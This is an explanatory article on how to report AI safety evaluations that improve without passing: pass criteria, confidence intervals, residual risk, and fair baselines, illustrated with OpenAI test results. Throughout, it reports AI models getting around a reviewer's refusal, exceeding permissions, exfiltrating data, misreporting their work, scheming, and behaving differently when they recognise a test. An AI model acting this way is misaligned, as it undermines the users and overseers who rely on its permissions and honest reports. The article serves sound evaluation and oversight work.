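# Reporting AI safety evaluations that improve without passing, and bounding the residual risk

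## What a safety evaluation measures and what residual risk means

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model to find out whether it could do something dangerous, or how often it does. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish some of the results. Often the new model does much better than the old one but still does not meet the standard.

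In a schematic case, a tester gave an old and a new model 1,000 tasks each, and every task offered a chance to do something the user had not permitted. The old model took that chance 120 times and the new one 6 times. Before the test, the developer had set a standard that the failure rate must be below 1%, shown with 95% confidence. The drop from 12% to 0.6% is far too large to be luck, but six failures are too many to show a rate below 1% with that confidence. Calling the problem "fixed" would be wrong, because the new model still did the forbidden thing six times and might do it ten times in another thousand tasks. Reporting only that the new model "failed" would also mislead, because readers would think it was no better than the old one and would probably assume that its real failure rate is above 1%, which the test did not show either. The verdict has to include both the large improvement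 and the unmet standard.

### What the numbers mean

A trial is one run of one test. A failure is a trial in which the model does whatever the test counts as unsafe, so the failure rate depends heavily on that definition. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes a test in which a second model, acting as reviewer, has just refused to let a coding agent run a command. The agent is allowed to stop or look for a safer way to do the job. The trial is a failure if the agent retries much the same command or gets around the reviewer through a gap in the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed 5% of these trials at its highest reasoning setting. Nearly all of those failures were retries. The model exploited a gap in only 0.3% of trials, so a tester who counted only that more serious behaviour would have reported a failure rate of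 0.3% instead of 5%.

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. Testers compare it with a baseline, usually the previous model's result on the same tests. Many public safety claims compare a model with a baseline, so they can be true of a model that meets no safety standard. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the Astra results, describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and "significantly more robust than its predecessors".

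The 0.6% in the schematic case is a point estimate, the single best guess at the model's underlying rate. That rate is the share of trials the model would fail if the tester could keep drawing tasks of the same kind forever. Six failures could also come from a model with a somewhat lower or higher underlying rate, and a confidence interval gives the range. For 6 failures in 1,000 independent trials, the usual exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. (The 95% means that if many testers repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate.) The standard concerns only how high the rate could be, and a one-sided calculation puts that limit just under 1.2%. Because that limit is above 1%, a model with a measured rate of 0.6% can miss a 1% standard. The old model's interval runs from about 10% to 14%, far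 above the new one's, so the improvement is not in doubt.

Published results sometimes include an interval around the measured rate. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of hostile prompts about cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, with an interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. Its failure rate was therefore 8.5%, and any rate from 5.6% to 11.6% is consistent with the data. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the same prompts.

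An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error, not for a grader that misses half of the failures or for test tasks unlike the ones users bring. It is also too narrow if the 1,000 trials were 50 tasks run 20 times each, since a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model can cause serious harm only if it is capable of the harmful act, its own tendencies or a person's request lead it to act, and the protections around it fail. Testers examine these conditions separately, and "passing" means something different for each.

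A capability test measures whether a model can do harm, such as writing a working exploit or correcting a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure. A model passes by scoring below a threshold, and one that scores above it may still be released, but with stronger protections. The result is informative only if the testers tried hard to draw the ability out. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might reveal more ability. Refusals can also lower a model's score. One OpenAI test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and its threshold is the expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra was above the threshold on three of the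 four tests of this kind, and OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which the company's own rules call for safeguards.

A propensity test measures what a model does when it has the means to cause harm and a choice about whether to use them. *PropensityBench* (2025) defines propensity as the likelihood that a model will pursue harmful actions if empowered. The benchmark gives the model simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities it lacks, then puts it under pressures such as scarce resources. Models frequently chose the high-risk tools. A model can therefore pass a capability test and fail a propensity test on the same hazard, which matters if the next version gains the missing capability. Passing a propensity test, such as the one in the schematic case, means that the model misbehaves less often than a stated rate in the situations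 tested.

A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold when somebody attacks them. These may include the model's training to refuse, as well as filters, monitors and account bans outside the model. The criteria for passing have to specify both how often the system refuses harmful requests and how often it allows harmless ones, because a system that refuses everything would have a perfect record against attackers. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, according to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, which the refusal rate alone would not show. Results also depend on which layer the testers attacked. The hostile cyber prompts described earlier went to the bare model without its production filters, so an 8.5% failure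 rate there does not mean that 8.5% of such attacks would get through the finished product.

A good result in one of these areas cannot substitute for a result in another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda drawn up by an international group of scientists, argues for testing capability and propensity together, because evaluators need the first to know what harm is possible and the second to know how likely it is. It also acknowledges that current tests are not sufficient to rule out any given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

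Both kinds of test also assume that the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere, an assumption that has become less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. Such a model may understate its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or hide its tendencies.

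### Stress tests and representative tests

In a stress test, testers pick inputs that are likely to cause failure, while in a representative test they sample inputs to resemble real use. The schematic case is a stress test because every task in it contains a temptation that most real tasks would not.

Most published safety results come from stress tests, which use hard inputs so that failures are common enough to count. If a model fails one ordinary request in 50,000, a tester who sends it 1,000 ordinary requests will most likely see no failures, and will learn nothing about whether the new model is better. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives similar warnings about its tests on teenage users, mental health, factual errors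 and dishonest reports about coding work.

Building a test this way also biases the comparison with the baseline. If testers collect the prompts that broke the old model, that model is almost guaranteed to score badly on them, so part of the new model's lead comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI acknowledges this about its hostile prompts, which attacking models had designed to break earlier GPT models. A related problem is that Astra might simply have learned to resist the attacks it trained on. OpenAI tried to limit this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

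A little arithmetic shows why the failure rate on a stress test is not the failure rate in deployment. Let *s* be the share of real requests that are as hard as the stress test, *h* the failure rate on those, and *e* the failure rate on all the easier ones. Then

deployment failure rate = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

The stress test measures *h*, the failure rate on hard requests, but not how common hard requests are or how often the model fails on easy ones. Suppose that *h* is 0.6%, that one request in a thousand is this hard, and that the model fails one easy request in 10,000. The deployment failure rate is then about 0.011%, more than fifty times lower than the stress-test rate. More than nine in ten of those failures come from easy requests, which the stress test doesn't include.

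The stress-test rate is a ceiling only if nothing in real use is harder than the test, though people often treat it as one. Testers can include only the difficulties they have thought of, and they had not thought of the Morse code prompt. Attackers also search for requests that work and send them again, rather than drawing requests at random, and this raises both *s* and *h*.

Representative tests come closer to the deployment rate, but each represents only a particular population, which a report needs to name. In one such test, OpenAI took more than 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra replace the last turn of each conversation in a simulated workspace, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. A monitoring model then graded what Astra did. The tasks are real, but they come from OpenAI employees, and the company cautions that the result is a better guide to risk inside the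 firm than to the safety of outside use.

The choice of inputs also affects how strict a standard is. A 1% failure rate may be hard to reach on a stress test, but for any serious harm it would be alarming on ordinary traffic.

### Residual risk

Engineers defined residual risk long before anyone tested language models. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place.

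For example, a seat belt makes injury in a crash less likely and less severe, but a belted driver can still get hurt. The residual risk is the likelihood and severity of injury with the belt on.

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Every product keeps some residual risk, so the guide calls the popular reading of "safe" as protected from all hazards a misunderstanding. It advises writers to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" so that nobody reads the name as a guarantee.

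Under this definition, a failure rate alone is not enough to determine risk. The guide splits the probability of harm into three elements: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. The 0.6% in the schematic case bears only on the second element, and only for the tasks in the test. It doesn't measure how often such tasks come up in real work, whether a monitor would stop the action in time, or how severe the harm would be. The rate would be the same whether the six forbidden actions were unwanted emails or deleted databases.

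Writers on AI sometimes move from the rate to the risk without explaining the step. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the engineering vocabulary to advanced AI systems and cite a real parallel to the schematic case. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research cut scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest that the remainder may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. That is a fair use of the term if readers don't take "under 1%" as the size of the risk. The figure measures how often the behaviour appeared in tests, and estimating the risk also requires working out what harm would follow from it.

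The size of the residual risk also depends on which protective measures are counted. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online dictionary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's protective measures from the risk that remains after the user has added more. For AI, the designer is the developer, and the user may be a company that puts the model behind its own access controls or one that gives it unrestricted access to its servers. Before release, a developer can measure at most the first kind.

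*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains how the risk-management standard for medical devices treats residual risk. A manufacturer that finds the overall residual risk unacceptable must add controls. It may also change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If these measures are not enough, it must abandon development. If the risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still tell users about any significant residual risk, such as side effects.

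### The documents, and the way to them

AI developers report residual risk in several kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and safeguards. System cards are mostly organised by test, and developers revise them. OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in its first month, once to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

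A risk report starts from possible harm rather than from a test. The developer describes how serious harm could happen, what protects against it, and how much risk it judges to remain. Parts of the report may stay confidential. For example, OpenAI published only a summary of the internal safeguards report on Astra because the details could help attackers.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name but skipped much of the practice, above all starting the argument when development begins instead of building it from test results at the end.

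Several steps separate a test result, such as six failures in a thousand trials, from a sentence in any of these documents. A criterion turns the counts into a verdict, and statistics turn them into an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound holds only for the hazards, settings and users that the tests covered, so an argument has to connect it to harm in actual use. A person with the authority to do so then has to accept or refuse the remaining risk. Someone writes the sentence that the public reads after all these steps, and a mistake at any of them can end up in it.

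## Setting a pass criterion and giving the verdict

A pass criterion is the condition a result must meet to count as a pass. In the schematic case, the developer chose a failure rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence. Suppose the tester had run only half as many tasks, 500 for each model, and counted 60 failures by the old model and 3 by the new one. The measured rates would still be 12% and 0.6%, but whether the new model passed would depend on the kind of criterion.

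### Kinds of criterion

The simplest criterion is a maximum measured failure rate. With a limit of 1%, a model that fails 3 of 500 trials passes, because its measured rate is 0.6%. A model whose true failure rate is above the limit can also pass by luck. If its true rate is 1.2%, it has about a 28% chance of failing four or fewer of 500 trials, which is few enough to pass. Passing by luck is even easier in a small test. A model with a true rate of 2% has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 50 trials with no failures. A developer with a mediocre model is therefore more likely to get a pass if it runs fewer trials.

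A maximum rate also has to specify the model's settings. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, a cheaper model OpenAI released in October 2026, had an error rate of 16.7% at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort on prompts meant to induce errors. Under a 5% limit, the model would fail at low effort and pass at maximum effort.

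Another common criterion is that the new model must be no worse than its predecessor. Many of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compare the two in this way. The card describes the model as generally "on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking on difficult conversations, with statistically significant improvements in two categories. Under this criterion, a new model can pass with any failure rate that the old model already had. In the schematic case, a new model that failed 59 of 500 tasks would pass.

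It can also let through a model that is worse. OpenAI notes that some minor regressions on an image test had low statistical significance, which is only weak reassurance if the test is small. If the old model failed 60 of 500 tasks and the new one failed 75, the rise from 12% to 15% would not be statistically significant, and a developer could accept several such rises in a row. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one avoid this problem by fixing a margin in advance. The whole confidence interval for the difference must fall within that margin, so a small, noisy study can't pass just because it failed to detect a difference.

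The criterion in the schematic case is a maximum failure rate of 1% with a stated confidence. To pass, a model's upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the counts, has to be below that limit. For 3 failures in 500, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.5%, so the model has not passed. Passing a 500-task test requires no more than one failure. Models at or above the limit rarely pass, since one with an underlying rate of exactly 1% would do so about 4% of the time. But models below the limit often fail too. One with an underlying rate of 0.6% would pass only about one time in five.

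Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, contain no rate and depend on expert judgement. As Help Net Security describes it, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Experts have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened.

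Experts can weigh evidence that a count misses, such as signs that a grader was marking the wrong thing. But if their judgement is the pass criterion, whatever they find convincing will pass, and an outsider can't rerun their judgement on the same data. That is a bigger problem when the experts work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A developer that has set a maximum rate with a stated confidence should allow for three verdicts. The model passes if the whole confidence interval lies below the maximum and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the maximum falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

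The interval here runs from the one-sided 95% lower bound to the one-sided 95% upper bound, which limits the chances of a wrong pass and a wrong fail to 5% each. For the old model, it runs from roughly 10% to 15%, a clear fail at a threshold of 1%. For the new model, it runs from about 0.2% to 1.5%, which spans the threshold, so the verdict is inconclusive even though the failure rate has fallen by 95%.

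The tester can work out the verdict for every possible count before running anything. With a 1% threshold and independent trials, the counts are:

| Trials | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0–1 failures | 2–9 failures | 10 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–4 failures | 5–15 failures | 16 or more |
| 2,000 | 0–12 failures | 13–28 failures | 29 or more |

If the new model kept failing at a rate of 0.6%, it would need about 2,000 trials to pass, since 12 failures in 2,000 give an upper bound just under 1%. But a model with an underlying rate of 0.6% has a little over a 40% chance of failing more than 12 of 2,000 tasks, and it would need roughly 4,500 trials to have a 90% chance of passing. A developer should therefore choose the threshold and the number of trials together, or it may set a test that a good model will probably not pass.

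A developer should report an inconclusive result as "has not passed", not as "has failed", and has to decide beforehand what such a result means for release. If an inconclusive result is good enough for release, the developer again has a reason to run small tests. With 50 trials and a 1% threshold, no result can pass and only three or more failures count as a fail, so most mediocre models would get an inconclusive result and be released. If an inconclusive result blocks release, the developer has a reason to run more trials.

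### Combining results across areas

An evaluation suite usually covers several areas, and the developer needs a rule for combining them. In a suite with five areas, for example, the old model's failure rates might be 12%, 3%, 3%, 1% and 1%, an average of 4%, and the new model's 0.6%, 3%, 3%, 1% and 4%. The average has dropped to 2.3%, a large improvement under a criterion based on the average, but the failure rate in the fifth area has quadrupled. If that area is deception and the first is mild rudeness, the new model is probably more dangerous than the old one.

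Something similar happens with the monitorability tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card. These measure how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. On average across the 13 evaluations, GPT-5.4 Thinking was slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat less so than the older GPT-5 Thinking. Results for individual groups of tests varied much more. Monitorability dropped substantially in two groups and rose in another that involved impossible tasks. One of the two groups that dropped combined three tests, and the whole drop came from one of them. Readers can see this only because OpenAI published the breakdown as well as the average.

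The alternative is to require a pass in every area, so that a gain in one can't hide a failure in another. This is much stricter than it looks, because a good model with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 areas has only a 12% chance of passing in all of them if the results are independent. Developers can use larger tests in each area, or they can require separate passes only in the areas where a failure would do serious harm and average the results for the rest. They must choose before they know which areas went badly.

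### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, after a mixed result, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October as planned. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it reported its work to the user.

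The model had also improved. Jain said it was less prone to laziness than earlier models, in that it kept working on a task when it ran into difficulty, and described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up easily at an obstacle, but in testing it sometimes went too far and tried to use a tool or service it didn't have proper permission for.

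*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Dishonesty and exceeding permissions make each other worse, because a user who gets a false account of the work may never learn that the model overstepped.

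The decision fits a rule that requires a pass in every area, since the gain in persistence did not make up for the losses elsewhere, but outsiders can't confirm that this was the rule. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, a test count or a numerical threshold, and Jain's published remarks don't quantify "the bar". "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but outsiders can't tell how near without figures. It is also unclear whether the bar was a fixed level or the performance of GPT-6 Astra. This matters because OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so a successor could be worse than Astra on this measure and still be better than Sol.

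The next release did not make the pass criterion any clearer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. The new system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting on its work was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

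So OpenAI released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one part of that area. Perhaps the regression was smaller than GPT-6.1's, or perhaps OpenAI weighed it differently. If OpenAI had published a threshold and the results of all three models, readers could tell which explanation is correct.

thezvi also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. The card gives some support for the first part: GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was under test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it could match its predecessor's score and still behave worse in use.

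### Criteria that move

A developer can turn a miss into a pass without changing the model, most easily by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. In the schematic case, the upper bound of 1.5% misses a 1% threshold but meets a 2% one, so a developer that picks 2% after testing can truthfully report that the model met its threshold. To prevent this, the developer can write down and date the threshold, confidence level, number of trials, model settings and grading rules before testing. If there is a good reason to change the threshold later, for example because the harm turns out to be less serious than expected, the developer can report the verdict under both thresholds.

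Tests change too, often for good reasons. A suite is saturated when nearly every model scores so close to perfect that the suite no longer separates better models from worse ones. OpenAI introduced its harder set of conversations because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated. Before the GPT-5.4 launch, it also replaced its benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with a version in which attackers adapt over several turns of conversation.

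A 1% limit on the old suite doesn't mean the same thing on a harder one, and a higher failure rate after the switch may reflect only the change of test. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem by running older models on the new jailbreak benchmark, where it found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Retesting older models keeps the comparison between models valid, but the developer still has to set a new pass limit. The baseline can also shift. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of earlier ones, so the figures may differ slightly from those it published at the earlier models' launch.

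A change is harder to judge when a developer drops a test on which its model did badly. OpenAI did this with the two monitorability tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, that accounted for much of GPT-5.4's regression. Its staff read samples from both tests and found that in Anti-Scheming, the monitor often flagged behaviour as suspicious when the grader did not count it as the relevant failure. In Memory, the model's reasoning often referred to a planted hint, but the grader judged that the final answer had not changed. OpenAI concluded that these mismatches might explain much of the regression, and said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

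The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't fully rule out a real problem in the Memory results. But a developer that examines its grader only after a bad result will find only the errors that made the model look worse. It should also read samples from the tests that improved, and keep publishing the old test beside the repaired one for at least one release.

Repeated testing can also produce a pass by chance. A model with an underlying rate of exactly 1% has about a 4% chance of passing a 500-task test. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the best result, the chance rises to about a third. Testing slightly different versions of the model has much the same effect when none is really better than the others.

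Retraining between attempts adds a different problem if the training material resembles the test. The prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.4 card measure whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in tool output. These tests came from the same data OpenAI used for training, and the company says they therefore don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

Running more trials after an inconclusive result is reasonable if the developer keeps the old ones in the count. In the schematic case, it could add 1,500 trials to the first 500 and apply the limit of 12 failures to the full 2,000. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is between 4% and 8%. A developer that expects to test in stages can set a stricter confidence level for each stage, so that the total probability of a wrong pass stays below 5%. It should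 also report how many times it ran the test and on how many versions.

### "Cannot rule out"

When tests of a dangerous capability are inconclusive, a developer may announce that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached a threshold, and then apply the safeguards for that level without first demonstrating the capability. This is a version of the three-way rule in which the developer treats an inconclusive result the same way as a result above the threshold.

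This is reasonable because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't draw the ability out, as with the biology test on which Astra declined to answer many questions. Also, if the company waits for a demonstration of the ability, the first one could come from someone outside the company.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it first thought GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber abilities, then concluded that it did after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules for the Critical level require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. They also require it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

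A developer can also effectively rule out a threshold, as OpenAI did when it judged that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the same system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

A developer can say it "cannot rule out" a capability both when a model nearly completed the hardest test available and when hardly anybody has tested the model. The phrase gives no probability, and if the developer never states what evidence would rule the capability out, no test result can overturn the verdict. Readers can interpret the verdict only if the developer also reports which tests it ran, how close the model came to completing them, and what result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

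## Reporting the size of an improvement and the failures that remain

Whatever its verdict, a developer also has to report how much better the new model is and what the model still gets wrong. In the schematic case with 1,000 tasks, the failure rate fell from 12% to 0.6%. A developer could describe this result in four ways that are all correct but leave very different impressions: a drop of 11.4 percentage points, 95% fewer failures, a twentyfold improvement, or a model that still does something forbidden in six of 1,000 tasks.

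### Four measures of the same change

Let *p₀* be the old model's failure rate and *p₁* the new model's. Then

- the absolute reduction is *p₀* − *p₁*, in percentage points;
- the relative reduction is (*p₀* − *p₁*) / *p₀*;
- the ratio of rates is *p₁* / *p₀*, which writers often turn upside down ("20 times fewer");
- the remaining rate is *p₁* itself.

A relative reduction does not show how common the failures were before the improvement. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, which describes a tool for teaching such measures, compares a risk that falls from 10% to 5% with one that falls from 2% to 1%. Both are 50% reductions, but the first prevents five events in a hundred and the second prevents one. Laypeople and health professionals both find an effect larger and more convincing when they see it in relative terms.

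An absolute reduction doesn't show what proportion of the failures was eliminated. A drop of five percentage points could take a model from 50% to 45%, which is hardly noticeable, or from 5.1% to 0.1%, which nearly eliminates the failure. The remaining rate alone doesn't show whether the model improved.

The ratio of the old failure rate to the new one is unstable when the new rate is close to zero. OpenAI tested models on a task that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted a failure if the model didn't admit this in its final message. At launch, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 10 times that of GPT-6 Astra. In a later appendix, after a slight update to the test, the rates were 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of almost 50. At rates this low, a change of one or two percentage points can halve or double the ratio.

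The same result also looks different when a developer counts successes instead of failures. On OpenAI's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Successes rose by less than 4%, but the failure rate fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised medical trials, asks for both the absolute and the relative effect on any yes-or-no outcome, with a confidence interval for each, because neither gives a complete picture alone. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests a less demanding approach, in which the event rate in each group plus one measure of effect can arguably convey the full picture.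 This would suit safety evaluations well, because readers can work out the other measures if a developer publishes both rates and the number of trials.

### The GPT-6 Astra workplace test

OpenAI tested Astra and earlier models in realistic office applications for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. A trial counted as a failure if the model caused an unintended outcome, such as making an unauthorised purchase or sending data to somebody who shouldn't have it. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

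| Outcome | Sol to Astra, no policy | Reduction | Sol to Astra, with policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% to 3.4% | 15.4 points, 82% | 8.0% to 3.0% | 5.0 points, 63% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% to 6.8% | 31.2 points, 82% | 7.4% to 4.3% | 3.1 points, 42% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% to 4.3% | 9.8 points, 70% | 8.8% to 4.5% | 4.3 points, 49% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% to 1.7% | 11.2 points, 87% | 8.4% to 1.4% | 7.0 points, 83% |
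| Security weakening | 8.1% to 0.0% | 8.1 points, 100% | 1.9% to 0.0% | 1.9 points, 100% |

The headline figure therefore depends on whether the policy is in place. The 82% reduction, measured without the policy, describes the model's own tendencies and matters to anyone who runs it that way. For ordinary users, who also had the policy with Sol, the reduction is 63%, or five points. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would wrongly credit the new model with an 84% reduction that is partly due to the policy.

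The policy reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as the new model did. Adding the policy to Sol cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, replacing Sol with Astra cut it to 6.8%, and doing both cut it to 4.3%. The two measures evidently prevent many of the same failures, so their separate reductions can't be added. Replacing Sol with Astra cut the rate by 82% without the policy but by only 42% with it. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones when the baseline risk differs, but a percentage reduction from one configuration may still not hold in another.

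The total also doesn't show which failures remain. OpenAI correctly says that the policy reduced Astra's overall rate, but Astra's data exfiltration rate was 4.5% with the policy and 4.3% without it. The difference may be noise, and readers can't check because the table has no trial counts or intervals. There is no sign that the policy reduces exfiltration, which is Astra's most frequent failure in the default configuration.

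The size of an improvement also depends on the comparison model. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model of Sol's generation, did better than Sol on this test. With the policy on, Terra's rate was 4.6% for both exfiltration and unauthorised transactions, so Astra, at 4.5% and 4.3%, was barely better. Astra's overall rate was 3.0%, compared with 5.7% for Terra, but that difference came from other categories.

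OpenAI's announcements used the more flattering figures. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a computer-use safety benchmark on which Sol failed 22.0% of the time and Astra 2.4%, a reduction of 89%. With Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra, a reduction of 58%. A footnote explains that OpenAI used a simpler research set-up to compare models from different companies, and that Codex users never experience the configuration without confirmation. A later post for business customers, with the same main title, says that Astra produced unintended outcomes "89% less often" than Sol. It adds that confirmation and automated review improved both models further, but gives no rates, so a business reader can't tell that the gap between the models shrinks when these protections are on. OpenAI's short safety overview says only that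 Astra's workplace behaviour is "significantly less likely" to be misaligned than Sol's.

A large improvement can still leave a high failure rate. In OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test, a model working in a professional setting runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction, and fails if it looks for a way around it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed 64% of these trials and Astra failed 19%, a reduction of 45 points, or 70%. OpenAI notes that the situations are mostly low-stakes and that the test leaves out safeguards that would plausibly stop many of the attempts. Those caveats make the 19% less alarming, but it is still far too high to say that Astra respects warnings.

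An odds ratio would make the result look even better, because it exaggerates the change when failures are common. The odds of failure, which are failures divided by successes, fell by 87%. Statistical software often produces odds ratios by default, so a developer that publishes one should print the two failure rates beside it.

### A fair baseline

A comparison between models is fair if the model is the only difference that affects the score. The test version is the easiest thing to get wrong. Sol's failure rate after a refusal by the reviewing model rose from 5% to 7.3% in the results OpenAI published on 22 September, which used a slightly updated test. If a developer had compared a new model on the old test with Sol on the new one, the change of test would have added 2.3 percentage points to the new model's apparent improvement.

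A test can also keep its name while its content changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merges the "harassment" category into "hate", so its "hate" scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. At the end of September, OpenAI gave a severe misalignment rate of 0.84% on the workplace test for dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 3.0%, because OpenAI had selected harder cases, written a new confirmation policy and reported only severe misalignment.

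Reasoning effort must also match between the results being compared. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest. The main alignment results in the Astra card are for maximum effort. Both choices are defensible, but comparing a figure from one document with a figure from the other mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the setting. The launch post gives each model's "maximum at any effort", so the figures for two models may come from different settings. For a failure rate, it is also unclear whether "maximum" means the best result or the worst.

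Sometimes the baseline was worse than the model before it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Part of Astra's gain over Sol in staying within bounds may therefore just reverse that decline, and a comparison with GPT-5.5 would show how much.

Small increases from one model to the next can add up, as they did across OpenAI's Instant models. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the unsafe rate was 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 9.2% and 15.5% for the next two models, and 19.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found that the last increase was not statistically significant and called the last two models comparable. But the final rate was two and a half times the first. The system card gives no test of that longer change, which is probably more important than the last increase.

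### An interval on the difference

Developers that publish confidence intervals usually give one for each model. The CONSORT guidance calls this a common error in medicine, where the interval should be for the difference between the groups. In the schematic case, the 11.4-point reduction has a 95% interval of about 9.3 to 13.5 points. The relative reduction, "95% fewer failures", has a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%.

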